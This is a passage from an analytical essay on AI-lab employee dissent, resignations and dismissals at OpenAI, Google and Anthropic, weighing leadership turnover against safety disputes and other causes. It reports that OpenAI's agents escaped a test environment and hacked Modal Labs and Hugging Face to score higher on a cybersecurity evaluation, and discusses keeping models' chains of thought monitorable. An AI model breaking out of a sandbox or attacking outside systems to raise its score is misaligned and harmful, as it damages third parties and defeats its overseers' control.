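|---|---|---|---|
| The employer supports it | 60% | 50% | 0.12/(0.12 + 0.40) ≈ 23% |
| The employer opposes it | 30% | 3% | 0.06/(0.06 + 0.024) ≈ 71% |

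The signatories in the first row are barely more distrustful than the workforce as a whole. Only 8.4% of staff sign the second letter, compared with 52% for the first, but most of those who sign it distrust the leaders. A letter with many signatures can therefore be weaker evidence of distrust than a letter with few.

An earlier letter in 2026 is closer to the second row. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon over terms that Anthropic had refused. Signers opposed a deal their employer might want, so the letter is better evidence of disagreement with management. But the dispute was about a contract, and neither company had recently replaced its chief executive.

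*Pacing the Frontier* came out 18 days after news broke of safety leader Heidecke's exit from OpenAI. Between the two, on 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said the world might have to pace AI development.

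The breach explains the timing of the letter better than the change of leader does. It alarmed people throughout the industry, whereas employees of Anthropic and Meta had little reason to react to a reorganisation at OpenAI. The breach may be only part of the explanation, because Anthropic had already argued in June that the world had no way to slow development deliberately.

### The dismissals of October 2026

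On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was partly about how much outsiders should see. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out a limited investigation, with Korbak as the technical contact. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Glaese wanted to keep outside organisations away from OpenAI's intellectual property, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

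The three also worried that new designs would make models harder to monitor. Current reasoning models write out steps on the way to an answer, known as a chain of thought, which researchers can read to spot misbehaviour. Balesni and others drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide these steps. He posted a related proposal in an internal channel that included the chief scientist, and discussed his own with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, and said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt.

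On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. The three researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking to The Information.

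| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the company fire them? | Korbak believes it was because he raised safety concerns | They broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Was it about METR? | Korbak says the company told him so verbally | It has not linked the dismissals to METR |
| Was it about Signal? | Korbak and Balesni say leaders cited disappearing messages | Signal was unapproved but not the only reason |
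| Was it about an executive's email? | Wang says the company gave this as her reason | It had no problem with her access itself |

OpenAI said it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" from the three safety researchers it fired, in a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It did not say what the breach was. The company has told the press that it does not discuss individual cases in detail, which is normal for an employer but leaves outsiders unable to check its account. The researchers say they never received a written explanation either.

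On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to give outside auditors the access it had promised, ensure its models could still be monitored, and set clear rules for working with outside organisations. Like the Turing Institute's staff, they wrote to people with formal responsibility and also reached the public, but unlike them, they had already lost their jobs. OpenAI replied the next day that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed that the whole industry had to preserve the ability to monitor models.

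The case may also be about a change of leader. Glaese had taken over all the safety teams less than three months earlier, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that norms at OpenAI seemed to be shifting. They argued that if people could be dismissed in October for conduct that was normal in September, nobody knew what was allowed. Workers at the gypsum plant had the same difficulty when Peele began to enforce rules that Old Doug had ignored.

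The resemblance is limited, because nobody has shown that Glaese changed the rules. She was already a senior leader at OpenAI, and the leak and an unprecedented investigation gave the company other reasons to become stricter. OpenAI had also acted against alleged leakers before. In April 2024 it fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over a document that he called harmless, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Sutskever and Leike still led Superalignment at the time.

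Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang told them that anyone who did so "could be next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three researchers have an obvious interest in this account, but their dismissals could frighten colleagues whichever side is right, as could OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a debate inside the company about the reasons for the firings. By the end of the month, 20 House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

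### Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21

An earlier dispute at Google shows more clearly how removing a research leader can set off a protest. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names from it. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google announced in early December that it had immediately accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

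Within days, employees were signing a petition in her support, and more than 2,600 eventually signed. They wanted Google to explain how it reached its decision about the paper and to commit to research integrity. Some of her team also sent demands to the chief executive, including a change in who managed them.

In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of its work on responsible AI. The next day it fired Mitchell, who had searched her work email for evidence about how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company.

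The petition followed Gebru's removal, but the disagreement over the paper had caused that removal, and employees might have objected to the treatment of the paper even if she had stayed. They could not have been reacting to the new leader, because Croak was appointed more than two months after the petition. They had lost a colleague many of them admired, in a way that suggested Google might suppress inconvenient research.

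### Dissent at Anthropic

The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 have largely stayed in charge, but two researchers still resigned publicly in 2026. This suggests that public dissent can occur without turnover at the top.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on 9 February. He warned that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and described pressure to set aside what mattered most, but gave no example of a decision by Anthropic's leaders. He planned to turn to writing and poetry.

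Jacob Coxon's departure on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a post on X that drew more than 125 million views, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that can improve itself. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he called on researchers at both companies to demand different conditions, and suggested agreements between competitors or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress.

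Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. The "three years" at the lab in the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) include his time at OpenAI. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to win might lead it to do. His resignation is therefore better evidence of distrust in the AI race than of distrust in Anthropic's leaders, and some of that distrust probably came from what he had seen at OpenAI.

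Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This suggests that at least one senior employee felt able to criticise the company openly without leaving. If so, some staff may criticise Anthropic publicly because they trust it not to punish them. Junior staff may feel less secure than the head of a research team.

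The two resignations show that public dissent can occur without turnover at the top, but two cases can't establish whether it is rarer at companies with stable leaders. Coxon's accusation applied equally to a company that had kept its founders and one that had lost most of its safety leaders.

### Turnover and the other causes

Most of the outside acts at OpenAI came soon after a change of safety leader:

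| Act | Most recent change | Main stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Sutskever and Leike left 3 weeks earlier | Contracts and fear of retaliation |
| Adler's post, January 2025 | Weng left about 2 months earlier | Speed of development |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | OpenAI replaced Heidecke less than 3 weeks earlier | No means of slowing down |
| Dismissed researchers' letter, October 2026 | Glaese took over about 3 months earlier | Dismissals, auditors and monitoring |

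The timing of the protests is weaker evidence of a link to leadership changes than it seems, because leaders changed so often. Changes occurred in May, July, October and November 2024, around April 2025, in early 2026 and in July 2026. The three-month periods after these changes cover about 18 of the 29 months between May 2024 and October 2026, so a protest on a random date would have had a roughly 62% chance of falling within one of them.

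Most of the departing leaders stayed quiet. Of the eight safety heads in the table who left their posts between May 2024 and July 2026, only Leike criticized OpenAI's safety record as he left. Hirschman would expect this silence when people with good alternatives leave.

Disputes over safety are a better-supported explanation, because nearly everyone who protested cited one. People may give reasons that make them look good, and someone passed over for promotion is unlikely to say so in a resignation letter. But several of these people had something to lose. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

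Money probably had more effect on who spoke and when than on what they believed. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant former staff could lose money if they criticized the company. Unvested shares still give employees at any developer a reason to stay and keep quiet, and OpenAI's planned stock market listing gives its staff another. Once the shares are safely theirs, employees can afford to leave and speak.

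The Hugging Face breach explains much of what happened between July and October 2026. It came shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* and led to the investigation in which Korbak and his employer fell out. The Wall Street Journal reported that METR's report on the breach was also a turning point for Coxon, who resigned days after reading it. Coxon worked at Anthropic, so a change of leader at OpenAI is very unlikely to have prompted the resignation.

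The job market may explain some of both the turnover and the protests, because when good jobs are easy to find, safety leaders leave more readily and their colleagues risk less by criticising an employer. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Sutskever and Weng co-founded new companies. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reports that several other former OpenAI staff have joined Anthropic.
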